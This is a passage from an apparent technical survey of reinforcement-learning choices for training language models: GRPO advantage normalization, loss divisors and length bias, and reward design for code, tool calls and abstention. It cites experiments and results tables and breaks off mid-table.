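The orthogonality assumption matters most here. A difficulty bias does harm when giving one problem more weight hinders learning on others, and the assumption rules that out. Ge and colleagues checked it by comparing gradients between pairs of problems, and found that they were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but became more coupled as it went on. They also found a correlation of 0.41 between reward variance and an estimate of curvature at the same point in training, which supports the basic idea but doesn't show a tight link.

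Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset with groups of eight. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. MATH is a dataset of competition problems sorted into five levels.

| Advantage | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, divided by group standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
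| Group mean, divided by batch standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| Group mean only | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

The standard deviation between runs was 0.4 to 1.5 points, so the lead over the mean-only version is fairly convincing on MATH and the easy GSM8K problems, where the runs differed least, but less convincing on the hard GSM8K problems. All three methods used the learning rate that worked best for the mean-only version, so the comparison wasn't biased toward division.

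Dividing by the batch standard deviation (the middle row) treats all problems in a batch alike, as the mean-only version does, yet it accounts for about 40% to 50% of the gain. That part must come from something other than the weighting of problems, such as changes in the common factor during training, or from chance.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage disappeared in one setting. The model solved 68% of its 256 training problems at the start. Late in training, it scored 86.1% on them with the mean-only version, 85.9% with the group version and 85.4% with the batch version, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three runs. Ge and colleagues note that in groups of eight with mixed outcomes, the division can change the relative weight of two problems by a factor of at most 1.5. The same limit applied to the smaller model, where the division helped, so they attribute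 the difference to the few problems the larger model had left to solve, which had similar pass rates.

On a harder training set, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about six points higher with the division than with subtracting the mean alone on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. This is weak evidence, because each method was run only once and the benchmark is small.

### The objection: noise

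Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, study models trained to act over several turns, for example in puzzles and web shops. They object that the division amplifies noise in groups whose rewards barely differ. Their argument splits each reward into two parts: the average reward that a given response would earn, and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. For a group of size $G$, they show that the squared error in the estimated gradient is at least

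$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}\cdot \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}(R)$ is the variance of the rewards on that problem. Without the division, the variance drops out of the formula, so the error does not necessarily grow as the rewards become more alike.

Suppose the noise in a grader's scores has a standard deviation of 0.05, so its variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.0025. On a problem where half the responses deserve 1 and half deserve 0, the total variance is about 0.25, and the ratio of noise variance to total variance is 0.01. On a problem where all responses are equally good, noise is the only source of variance, so the ratio is 1. Dividing by the spread therefore makes the minimum squared error a hundred times larger on the second problem, where there is nothing to learn. With a mean-only advantage, the minimum would be the same for both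 problems.

The objection has two limits. First, the division does harm by giving a noisy problem more influence on the shared update. That problem's own gradient is no less reliable, because the division scales its signal and noise by the same factor. Second, the formula gives zero when the same response always earns the same reward, as when a program compares a final answer with a known one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is then vacuous. The bound applies instead to language-model graders, unreliable tests and environments with random outcomes.

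A weaker version of the objection applies even with a perfect verifier, because every group is a small sample of the model's possible responses. If the gradients of different responses point in largely unrelated directions, the random part of a group's update depends on the sum of its squared advantages. Dividing by the spread makes this sum equal G in every mixed group. A group with one correct response therefore adds as much sampling noise to the batch as one with half its responses correct, but its useful signal is only about two thirds as large, if correct and wrong responses differ equally clearly in both groups.

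The experiments in *RAGEN-2* don't isolate the division, but they include runs of both GRPO and Dr. GRPO with a 3-billion-parameter model. The peak success rates were:

| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid) | 70.9% | 23.2% |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics questions) | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Countdown (reaching a number by arithmetic) | 95.7% | 96.5% |

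FrozenLake is the only one of these tasks with random outcomes (2% of moves go wrong), so GRPO should have trouble there if the objection is right. Instead, GRPO did far better than Dr. GRPO. These runs give no support for dropping the division, but they don't refute the objection either, because Dr. GRPO also averages over tokens differently.

*RAGEN-2* also contains an argument for dividing. Its main claim is that groups with similar rewards produce weak reward gradients, which lets the KL penalty and any bonus for varied output dominate the update. Dividing by the spread counteracts this weakening. This matters only in runs that use a KL penalty or such a bonus, and several of the reasoning recipes described earlier use no KL penalty.

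### Leave-one-out baselines and batch normalization

A leave-one-out baseline subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group, which only multiplies the mean-only advantages by G/(G−1). In a group of eight with one correct response, the advantages become 1 and −0.14 instead of 0.875 and −0.125. The factor is the same for every problem, so a leave-one-out baseline gives easy and hard problems the same relative weights as Dr. GRPO.

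Batch normalization of advantages usually subtracts each group's own mean, then divides by the standard deviation of all the resulting advantages in the batch. If a batch has three groups of eight responses with pass rates of 1/8, 1/2 and 7/8, the average variance is 0.156, so the advantages are divided by its square root, 0.395. The half-solved group then gets advantages of ±1.26, and the group with one correct response gets 2.21 and −0.32. The absolute advantages in the half-solved group still add up to 2.3 times the total in each of the other groups, the same ratio as without division.

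The common factor varies from batch to batch. If every group is half-solved, the batch standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are ±1. Late in training, perhaps only one group in ten is still half-solved and the rest are all correct. If the software includes the all-correct groups, the standard deviation falls to 0.16 and the advantages in the half-solved groups rise to ±3.16. Each half-solved group then contributes much more to the update, which partly makes up for there being so few of them. If the software removes the all-correct groups first, the advantages stay at ±1. Two programs described as normalizing by batch can therefore behave quite differently.

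Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published comparison of these options in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 48 problems per batch, 16 responses per problem and rewards of 1 and −1. For each run, they fitted a curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems to estimate the ceiling training was approaching and how efficiently it got there.

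The ScaleRL study first compared group-std normalization, batch normalization and the mean-only advantage in runs of roughly 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and all three performed similarly. The researchers chose batch normalization for their final recipe, ScaleRL, because they considered it theoretically sound and found it marginally better. They then swapped group-std normalization into that recipe and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. The estimated performance ceiling stayed within 0.02 of the original, the margin of error they had derived from three repeated runs. By comparison, computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the earlier, shorter tests.

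This is good evidence that the normalizer makes little difference to average accuracy when the verifier is exact and all problems use the same reward scale. It doesn't show that the choice is always harmless, because rewards in this study had only two levels and an average over held-out problems can hide a shift from easy problems to hard ones. The longer runs also did not include a mean-only version. AdamW's epsilon was unusually low, at $10^{-15}$, so the optimizer could cancel out almost any fixed difference in the size of the advantages.

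Published recipes use different normalizers. *DeepSeek-R1* and *DAPO* divide by the group's standard deviation, while *Kimi k1.5* only subtracts the mean. Khatri and colleagues list Magistral, a 2025 reasoning model from Mistral AI, as using batch normalization. Results are similar with 0/1 rewards, so the choice is better based on the grader and the tasks. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is less suitable when the grader is noisy and more suitable when tasks have different reward scales.

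### Groups in which every response earns the same reward

A group whose responses are all correct or all wrong has only zero advantages. Such a zero-variance group teaches the model nothing about correctness, whichever of these normalizers the developer uses. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

| Chance of solving the problem | G = 8 | G = 16 |
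|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 12.5% or 87.5% | 34% | 12% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |

The share of these groups tends to grow during training as the model learns to solve more problems. Generating their responses still takes compute, but fewer groups contribute to the update.

Larger groups are more likely to contain both outcomes, but when the number of responses per batch is fixed, each batch covers fewer problems. Khatri and colleagues tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 responses per problem while keeping the total constant, and their fitted curves barely changed.

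The simplest remedy is filtering, which leaves zero-variance groups out of the loss. These groups already have zero gradient, but removing them changes the number of groups the loss is averaged over. Suppose 12 of the 48 groups in a batch have mixed rewards. Averaging over all 48 makes the update a quarter as large as averaging over the 12. It also gives a batch with 24 mixed groups twice the total weight of a batch with 12. Khatri and colleagues found that filtering reached a higher ceiling in their shorter runs, though removing it from the finished recipe changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error.

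*DAPO* refills the batch through dynamic sampling. The software generates responses to a set of problems, discards every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and draws more problems until it has the planned number of mixed groups. Every update therefore uses the same number of informative groups. If a quarter of groups are mixed, filling a batch of 48 takes about 192 problems, or 3,072 responses at 16 each instead of 768. Khatri and colleagues left this step out when they tested DAPO's method because they expected it to have a similar effect to a larger batch.

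Dynamic sampling leaves the difficulty bias unchanged. A hard problem still contributes to the update only when one of its groups contains both correct and incorrect answers, and refilling the batch increases the number of mixed groups from all problems alike.

**Choosing problems in advance.** A developer can also avoid generating useless groups. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem once its pass rate reached 90%, which raised the performance ceiling in their shorter runs. Ge and colleagues' method, IS-GRPO, keeps a running estimate of each problem's standard deviation and draws problems in proportion to it, but still divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. A problem with half the standard deviation is therefore drawn half as often, but each draw gives its pass-rate gradient twice the weight. The two effects cancel, so in theory training again optimizes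 the plain average pass rate. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment on mostly solved problems, IS-GRPO reached 87.1% late in training, compared with 85.9% for ordinary GRPO and 86.1% for the mean-only version.

**Filtering by variance.** Wang and colleagues also discard groups whose rewards differ only a little. They rank the groups in a batch by reward variance and keep the top groups that together account for 90% of the total variance. On Sokoban, this kept about three of every eight problems and raised the success rate from 12.9% to 23.6%. They also split the groups into quarters by variance and trained a separate model on each. The models trained on the two highest-variance quarters reached success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, while those trained on the two lowest reached 10.7% and 11.0%.

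With 0/1 rewards, this kind of filter removes the low-variance groups that GRPO's division would give extra weight. A group of eight with one correct response has a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.25 for a half-solved group, so the filter discards the harder problem first. Filtering can also hurt performance when all groups have similar variances, because low variance is then no sign of a useless problem. In one such FrozenLake setting, it lowered GRPO's success rate by five percentage points.

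## Averaging the loss over tokens

The normalizer gives each response one advantage, which the training software applies to every token of the response. The software then sums the token terms of the loss and divides by a number. Responses to the same problem can differ in length by a factor of ten, and the divisor determines how much a long response counts compared with a short one. The choice of divisor can change how long a model's answers become even when the reward has no length term.

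### Three divisors

With $|o_i|$ again standing for the number of tokens in response $i$, the weight on each of its tokens is

- $A_i / (G\,|o_i|)$ in GRPO, which divides by the response's own length,
- $A_i / (|o_1| + \dots + |o_G|)$ in DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group,
- $A_i / (G\,L)$ in Dr. GRPO, where $L$ is a constant such as the maximum response length.

Suppose a group has two correct responses of 1,500 tokens each and two wrong ones of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. The group has 12,000 tokens, and $L$ is 10,000. With group-std normalization, both wrong responses have an advantage of −1. (Dr. GRPO would give −0.5, but using −1 throughout makes the divisors easier to compare.) The table shows the size of the weights on the two wrong responses, with the weights per token in millionths.

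| Divisor | Per token: 1,000-token response | Per token: 8,000-token response | Whole response: 1,000 tokens | Whole response: 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own length (GRPO) | 250 | 31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Group total (DAPO) | 83 | 83 | 0.083 | 0.667 |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | 25 | 25 | 0.025 | 0.2 |

The policy gradient weights every token equally, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. GRPO instead gives each response equal weight by dividing its loss by its length, so it penalizes each token of an 8,000-token failed response only one eighth as much as each token of a 1,000-token one.

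DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight responses in the same proportions within a group, but not across problems. Suppose another problem in the batch produces four responses of 500 tokens, again half of them correct, for a group total of 2,000. DAPO's weight per token is then 500 millionths, six times as much as in the first group, while Dr. GRPO's constant still gives 25 millionths. DAPO's divisor therefore gives both problems equal total weight, whereas the constant gives the problem with long responses six times as much as the other. This reweighting is in addition to the difficulty bias from dividing by the standard deviation. Software that divides by the token count of the whole batch avoids the difference in token weight between problems, but its divisor changes from batch to batch.

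The value of the constant matters little. Liu and colleagues note that constants other than the length limit also work and change only the size of the gradient, and Adam cancels most of that change.

Switching from GRPO to PPO doesn't necessarily remove the length divisor. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues checked the PPO code in five open-source projects, including TRL and verl, and found that all five divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect the habit comes from pretraining, which packs text into fixed-length contexts, so averaging over tokens divides by a constant.

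### The length bias

Dividing the loss by a response's own length replaces $A_i$ with $A_i/|o_i|$ in the policy gradient. This favors shorter correct responses, because each of their tokens gets a stronger upward push, and longer wrong responses, because each of their tokens gets a weaker downward push. Liu and colleagues call this the response-level length bias.

The bias need not change the average length. Take a group with one correct and one wrong response at each of two lengths, 1,000 and 8,000 tokens:

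| Response | Own-length divisor | Constant divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +8 | +1 |
| Correct, 8,000 tokens | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −8 | −1 |
| Wrong, 8,000 tokens | −1 | −1 |

The numbers are relative weights per token within each column. If each response's probability changes in proportion to its weight, under GRPO the short correct response gains as much probability as the short wrong one loses, and the same holds for the long pair. The overall average length stays the same, but correct answers become shorter on average and wrong answers become longer. With a constant divisor, the average length of each group stays the same.

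The average does change when length and correctness are related. Suppose three responses have 1,000 tokens, one has 8,000, and two of the four are correct. Under the same assumption, and with the probabilities still summing to one, the table shows how many percentage points the share of long responses changes for each point of accuracy gained.

| The long response is | Constant divisor | Own-length divisor |
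|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.50 | +0.22 |
| Wrong | −0.50 | −0.22 |

GRPO's divisor therefore slows growth in length when long responses are better and slows shortening when they are worse. Real responses share tokens and reasoning patterns, so their probabilities don't move independently, and the example indicates only the direction of the effect.

### The Dr. GRPO experiment

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model (one that has learned only to continue text), once with GRPO and once with their own method, Dr. GRPO. In both runs they used questions from the MATH dataset and rewards of 1 and 0. They compared the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

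Responses got longer in both runs as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept getting longer even after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers with no loss of accuracy. In a second comparison, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining, GRPO again raised both accuracy and length, and Dr. GRPO again limited the length.

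Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses also grew steadily during training. Many readers took that growth as a sign of deeper reasoning.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the length divisor, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gave hard problems extra weight. Hard problems produce many wrong answers, which are probably long, so this second change could also affect the length of wrong answers. Removing the length divisor is the more likely cause of the shorter wrong answers, because the derivation predicts that effect, but how much each change contributed is unknown.

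Two other studies do not settle how large the effect is. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about length and test it on the arithmetic game Countdown. They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. When the model learned only from its correct responses, wrong answers stayed about as long as correct ones.

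This suggests that learning from wrong responses drives the growth, but both methods used the same divisor throughout, so the result doesn't show that the divisor is responsible. The two methods also failed on different problems. GRPO solved 71% of the test problems and the correct-only method 54%, so the problems GRPO still got wrong were probably harder and needed longer attempts. Correct answers became slightly longer under GRPO, whereas the bias alone would shorten them.

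Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a model on either only its correct responses or only its wrong ones, using both standard GRPO and Liu and colleagues' variant. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 were 0.4 to 1.8 points lower with the variant than with standard GRPO.

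The study doesn't report response lengths, but it does report how much accuracy falls when the model has to finish within 8,192 tokens. The bias should be clearest when the model trains on only wrong responses. In that setting, the limit lowered AIME accuracy by 5.3 points with standard GRPO and 4.9 with the variant, and AMC accuracy by 4.8 and 4.2 points, respectively. If the variant had made responses much shorter, the limit should have lowered its accuracy much less, so the effect on this model was probably small.

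### Does token-level loss make responses longer?

*DAPO* also attributes longer responses to GRPO's divisor. Very long responses often contain gibberish or repeated words, and averaging the loss within each response weakens the penalty on each of those tokens. The model also learns less from each step of a good long solution. In the paper's training of a 32-billion-parameter model, per-response averaging led to an unhealthy rise in length and in the randomness of the model's choices. Switching to token-level loss, which weights all tokens in a group equally, made the growth in length steadier but added only one point to the AIME score.

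Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Ring-Zero*. They trained a trillion-parameter model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. In the first stage, they used a token-level loss that summed the token terms without dividing by length, which is equivalent to dividing by a constant. They chose this loss to encourage longer answers, since base models tend to write short ones. In a test on a 104-billion-parameter model, responses became much longer with the token-level loss but stayed about the same length when each response's loss was divided by its length.

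Responses eventually became too long and repetitive. Tang and colleagues collected the shortest correct ones, had the model remove redundant passages, and trained the original base model to imitate the edited responses. For the next stage of reinforcement learning, they switched to GRPO's divisor, which averages the loss within each response, to keep responses from growing out of control again. The model's AIME 2025 score rose from 87.3% to 91.6% during that stage. The model could therefore still improve with per-response averaging at this scale, although the stage also dropped the KL penalty and had no token-level run for comparison.

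Tang and colleagues call the unwanted growth in response length "length inertia". Responses kept getting longer during training, even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely improved the reward. They argue that this happens because token-level loss gives more credit to longer sequences, so the model learns that writing more is a safer way to collect reward.

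The growth is well documented, but this explanation is doubtful. A response gets one reward however long it is, so extra tokens don't add reward. Token-level loss gives a longer response a larger total update, upward if it is correct and downward if it is wrong, so it favors length overall only if longer responses to the same problem are correct more often. That is plausible for a base model that is just learning to work through problems step by step, and GRPO's divisor would then slow the growth, as in the example above.

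Responses to simple questions may also have grown longer because of training on hard ones. The model uses the same parameters for both, so an increase in length learned on hard problems can spread to easy ones. When all the responses to a problem are correct, their advantages are zero, so the reward does nothing to keep them short. Tracking the same simple questions in a run with per-response averaging would help separate the effect of the divisor from this spillover.

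Liu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues can therefore both be right about what they observed. Removing GRPO's divisor can shorten responses when long ones are mostly failures and lengthen them when long ones are mostly successes. This relation between length and correctness probably explains the different results, but that has not been established, because the two studies also differ in model size, length limits, clipping and the use of a KL penalty.

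### When per-response averaging becomes unstable

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained each of two small models with per-response averaging and, separately, with token-level averaging, keeping group-std normalization throughout. Unlike the Dr. GRPO experiment, this comparison changes the length divisor without changing how the advantages are computed. Neither version had a KL or length penalty.

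On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, per-response averaging was unstable and gave poor accuracy compared with token-level averaging. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it trained stably and reached similar accuracy.

Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much response lengths vary within a group, which they measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). In the first ten steps of token-level training, it averaged 1.10 for the base model and 0.45 for the distilled one. The variation in length between problems was about the same for both models (0.45 and 0.50).

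If a group of the distilled model's responses averages 4,000 tokens, a coefficient of variation of 0.45 means a standard deviation of 1,800 tokens. GRPO then gives each token in a 2,200-token response (one standard deviation below the mean) 2.6 times the weight of each token in a 5,800-token response (one above). For the base model, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, which implies many short responses and a few very long ones. The weights can then differ far more, and a handful of short responses can dominate the update.

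Response lengths during training were also consistent with this bias. With per-response averaging, the base model's wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones. DRPO, another method in the study that averages over each response's own tokens, likewise had this problem on the base model and trained stably on the distilled one.

The explanation is based on only two models, which also differ in their reasoning ability, their length limits (8,000 and 16,000 tokens) and the numerical precision used in training. A direct test would vary the spread of lengths while keeping the model the same.

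A failed replication in the same study indirectly supports the idea that training needs to penalize long wrong responses. Nohara and colleagues tried Group Filtered Policy Optimization, a method meant to shorten reasoning, by sampling 16 responses per problem and training on only the 8 shortest. Both models wrote longer responses than they did with the ordinary token-level method. The suspected reason is that the filter also discards long wrong responses, so the model never learns to avoid them. GRPO's divisor has a similar but milder effect, since it keeps those responses but reduces the weight of their tokens.

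### Choosing a divisor

For a base model whose responses vary widely in length, dividing by the group's total token count or by a constant is safer than averaging per response. Both penalize each token of a long failure as strongly as each token of a short one, and per-response averaging performed badly in the only one of these comparisons to change just the divisor on such a model. For a model that already writes long reasoning of fairly even length, results from Nohara et al. and Mu et al. suggest the choice has little effect on accuracy.

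None of these studies directly compares dividing by the group total with dividing by a constant. The constant follows the policy gradient more closely, so it suits a developer who wants the highest average pass rate. The group total keeps problems with long responses from dominating a batch.

If responses keep getting longer while the reward stays flat, switching to GRPO's divisor may stop the growth, as it did for Tang and colleagues. But this divisor also weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, so it is a poor substitute for a length penalty. An explicit length reward lets the developer decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer.

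Both useful reasoning and the length bias can make responses longer, so a rise in average length is weak evidence for either. Plotting length separately for correct and wrong responses is more informative, provided the curves cover a fixed set of problems. Otherwise, wrong answers can seem to get longer just because the model has solved the easier problems and the harder ones remain.

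## Scoring correctness: all-or-nothing or partial credit

The normalizer and the length divisor determine how strongly a difference in reward acts on each token. The correctness score determines which responses differ in reward in the first place. Developers mostly choose among five kinds:

| Score | Fully correct | Wrong | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| Share of tests passed | 1 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.9 with ten tests |
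| Graded matching, as in ToolRL | 3 | −3 | depends on how many parts match |
| Abstention reward | 1 | −λ | 0 for declining to answer |
| Confidence-scoring reward | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | depends on the stated confidence $c$ |

### Binary scores

A binary score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and code normally has to pass every test to score 1. Training then raises the chance of a fully correct answer, which most benchmarks also measure.

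Any response that the verifier accepts earns the full reward of 1, however the model arrived at it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess earns 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. A response whose reasoning errors happen to cancel out also earns 1, as does a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

The other weakness is that every failure earns the same 0. Jiang, Wang and colleagues object in *TAPO* that sound reasoning with a slip in the final answer gets the same penalty as nonsense. Their method sometimes takes a correct response, changes its final answer and gives the altered version a fixed advantage, so that the model can learn to distinguish the reasoning from the result. The correctness score stays binary. Mathematics problems with a single final answer have no obvious parts to score separately, so the main evidence on partial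 credit comes from code.

### The share of tests passed

If a problem has $K$ tests, the partial-credit score for a program is

$$R = \frac{\text{number of tests passed}}{K}$$

Training on this score raises the average share of tests passed, which is not the same as the chance of passing them all. Suppose a problem has ten tests, several of them with large inputs, and none of four sampled programs passes everything:

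| Program | Tests passed | Advantage, binary score | Advantage, share (mean-only) | Advantage, share (group-std) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, too slow for large inputs | 7 | 0 | +0.40 | +1.57 |
| Prints the same answer every time | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Efficient method with an indexing error | 2 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.39 |
| Crashes at once | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −1.18 |

The binary score gives no signal here. Scoring by the share of tests passed does rank the programs, but it makes the brute-force program more likely and the efficient method less likely, even though the efficient method may need only one corrected line. It also ranks a program that prints a constant above the efficient one, because that constant is the correct answer to three of the tests.

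Having a correct program in the group does not fully fix the ranking. If the fourth program passed all ten tests instead of crashing, its advantage under group-std normalization would be +1.41, but the brute-force program would still get +0.47. Binary scoring would instead make all three failed programs less likely.

With partial credit, a model can continue to favor a safe partial solution. Brute force earns 0.7 every time. If the efficient method is fully correct with probability $p$ and otherwise passes two tests, it earns $0.2 + 0.8p$ on average, which exceeds 0.7 only when $p$ is above 62.5%. With the binary score, the efficient method earns more on average than brute force at any $p$ above zero.

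Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two scores in pairs of training runs that differed only in the reward. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset and tested them on 403 others. Each run took 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 responses per problem, and used no KL penalty. RLOO in the table is a method that uses a leave-one-out baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The last two columns give the chance that at least one of 16 attempts passes every test.

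| Model and method | One attempt: binary | One attempt: share | 16 attempts: binary | 16 attempts: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

A two-point gap is only about eight test problems, so no single row is convincing. But rewarding the share of tests passed gave lower scores with 16 attempts in all four comparisons, and it never raised the score with one attempt by more than 0.3 points.

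Partial credit sped up early learning with GRPO. The effect was weaker with RLOO, probably because only GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which amplifies small reward differences when no program passes every test. By the end of training, the distilled model had learned almost the same problems with partial credit as with all-or-nothing scoring. The results of the two GRPO runs matched on 97% of the training problems.

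Two refinements did not help much either. Giving more weight to difficult tests resulted in 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16. Using the share of tests passed for the first 256 steps and the binary score afterwards resulted in 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as using the binary score throughout.

A lack of distinct rewards did not explain the problem, since 47% of responses in groups with differing rewards scored between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore examined the direction of the updates. On 392 problems where an early version of the model had produced no fully correct program, they took one small GRPO step, using advantages based on the share of tests passed, and measured the change in probability of a known correct program. On average, the probability barely rose. It rose clearly when they added a correct program to the group, but this was an easier test because the added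 program was a rewritten copy of the one they were measuring.

DeepSeek-R1 also sorted the failed programs into near misses and programs with a fundamentally wrong approach. In 36.5% of the 318 problems with both kinds, the best wrong-approach program passed more tests than the best near miss. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, at least one wrong-approach program had a positive advantage while a near miss had a negative one. One such wrong-approach program had to compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells. It multiplied all the cells together and divided by that cell, which passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it too slow.

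These figures depend on a language model's judgment of what counts as a near miss, and a slow but working program can be a useful step toward a fast one. Even so, the figures are a plausible explanation for the disappointing test scores.

The comparison is weaker evidence about very hard problem sets, because the trained models solved about three quarters of the training problems at least once, which gave the binary score plenty of successes to reinforce. If a model almost never passes every test, training cannot get started with a binary score. Li and colleagues cite DELTA, a 2025 project that first rewarded the share of tests passed on synthetic problems of this kind, then switched to a binary score.

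### Graded matching of tool calls

A tool call names a tool, such as a booking service, and supplies values for its arguments. If the training data contains the right call, the verifier can compare the two part by part without running the tool. *ToolRL* (2025) awards points for the tool name, the argument names and the argument values, and converts them to a score between −3 and 3. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same score:

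$$R = 6\cdot\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points possible}} - 3$$

The points for tool names are the number of names that appear in both the predicted and correct calls, divided by the number of distinct names that appear in either. If a response contains several calls, the software pairs them with the correct ones in whatever way gives the most points. Within each pair, argument names earn points the same way as tool names, and each matching argument value earns one point.

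Suppose the correct response is a single restaurant booking with a place, a date and a number of guests. A response can earn up to five points, one for the tool name, one for the argument names and three for the values.

| Response | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 5 | 3 |
| Right booking plus an unneeded call to another tool | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Wrong date | 4 | 1.8 |
| Right tool and argument names, all values wrong | 2 | −0.6 |
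| Wrong tool, no argument names in common | 0 | −3 |

The score lets the model learn the structure of a call before it can fill in every value. It also gives 80% of the possible points to a booking for the wrong day, which may be worse for the user than no booking. Unneeded calls reduce the score only slightly, and may not reduce it at all. If the software compares tool names as sets, a second booking with different values leaves the set unchanged. A developer should check this case before training.

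The binary alternative rewards only an exact match. A baseline in *SpaceTools* (2025) gives 1.0 if the format, the tool name and all arguments are right. *MATCH* (2026), which reviews these rewards, lists Tool-N1 as another binary design and Tool-Zero as a compromise that changes how strictly it scores the parts as training proceeds. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) uses ToolRL's partial credit for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which shows that partial credit is practical at that scale, but not that it beats a binary score.

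Partial credit should mislead less often for tool calls than for code, because a call with one wrong value is usually one edit away from correct, while a program that passes seven tests can still be far from correct. This is a conjecture until someone tests it as carefully as Li and colleagues tested code.

### Rewarding the model for declining

A third reward level can make "I don't know" better than a wrong answer. Let the rewards be $r_c$ for a correct answer, $r_d$ for declining and $r_w$ for a wrong answer. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, answering beats declining when

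$$p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w > r_d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{r_d - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

The threshold is the middle reward's position between the lowest and the highest, as a fraction of the range. It is 50% for rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and also for rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. With rewards of 1, 0 and −λ, the threshold is λ/(1+λ), which is 67% for λ = 2, 91% for λ = 10 and 95% for λ = 20. If declining earns the same as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

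Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can move this threshold. Suppose a group of eight has one declined response and λ = 10. If the other seven are correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the declined response gets an advantage of −2.65. If one of the seven is wrong, the standard deviation is 3.6 and the declined response gets +0.14. The division magnifies the push to answer and shrinks the effect of the large penalty. Averaged over all outcomes for the other seven, the declined response's advantage is zero when answers are right about 75% of the time, instead of 91%. Subtracting only the mean keeps the threshold at 91%. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the division leaves the threshold at 50% by symmetry.

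Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The binary reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-level reward was the same, except that declining to answer scored 0. The percentages below are averages over the four sets, and the remainder is the share of questions the models declined to answer.

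| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieved documents | binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | three levels | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | binary | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | three levels | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
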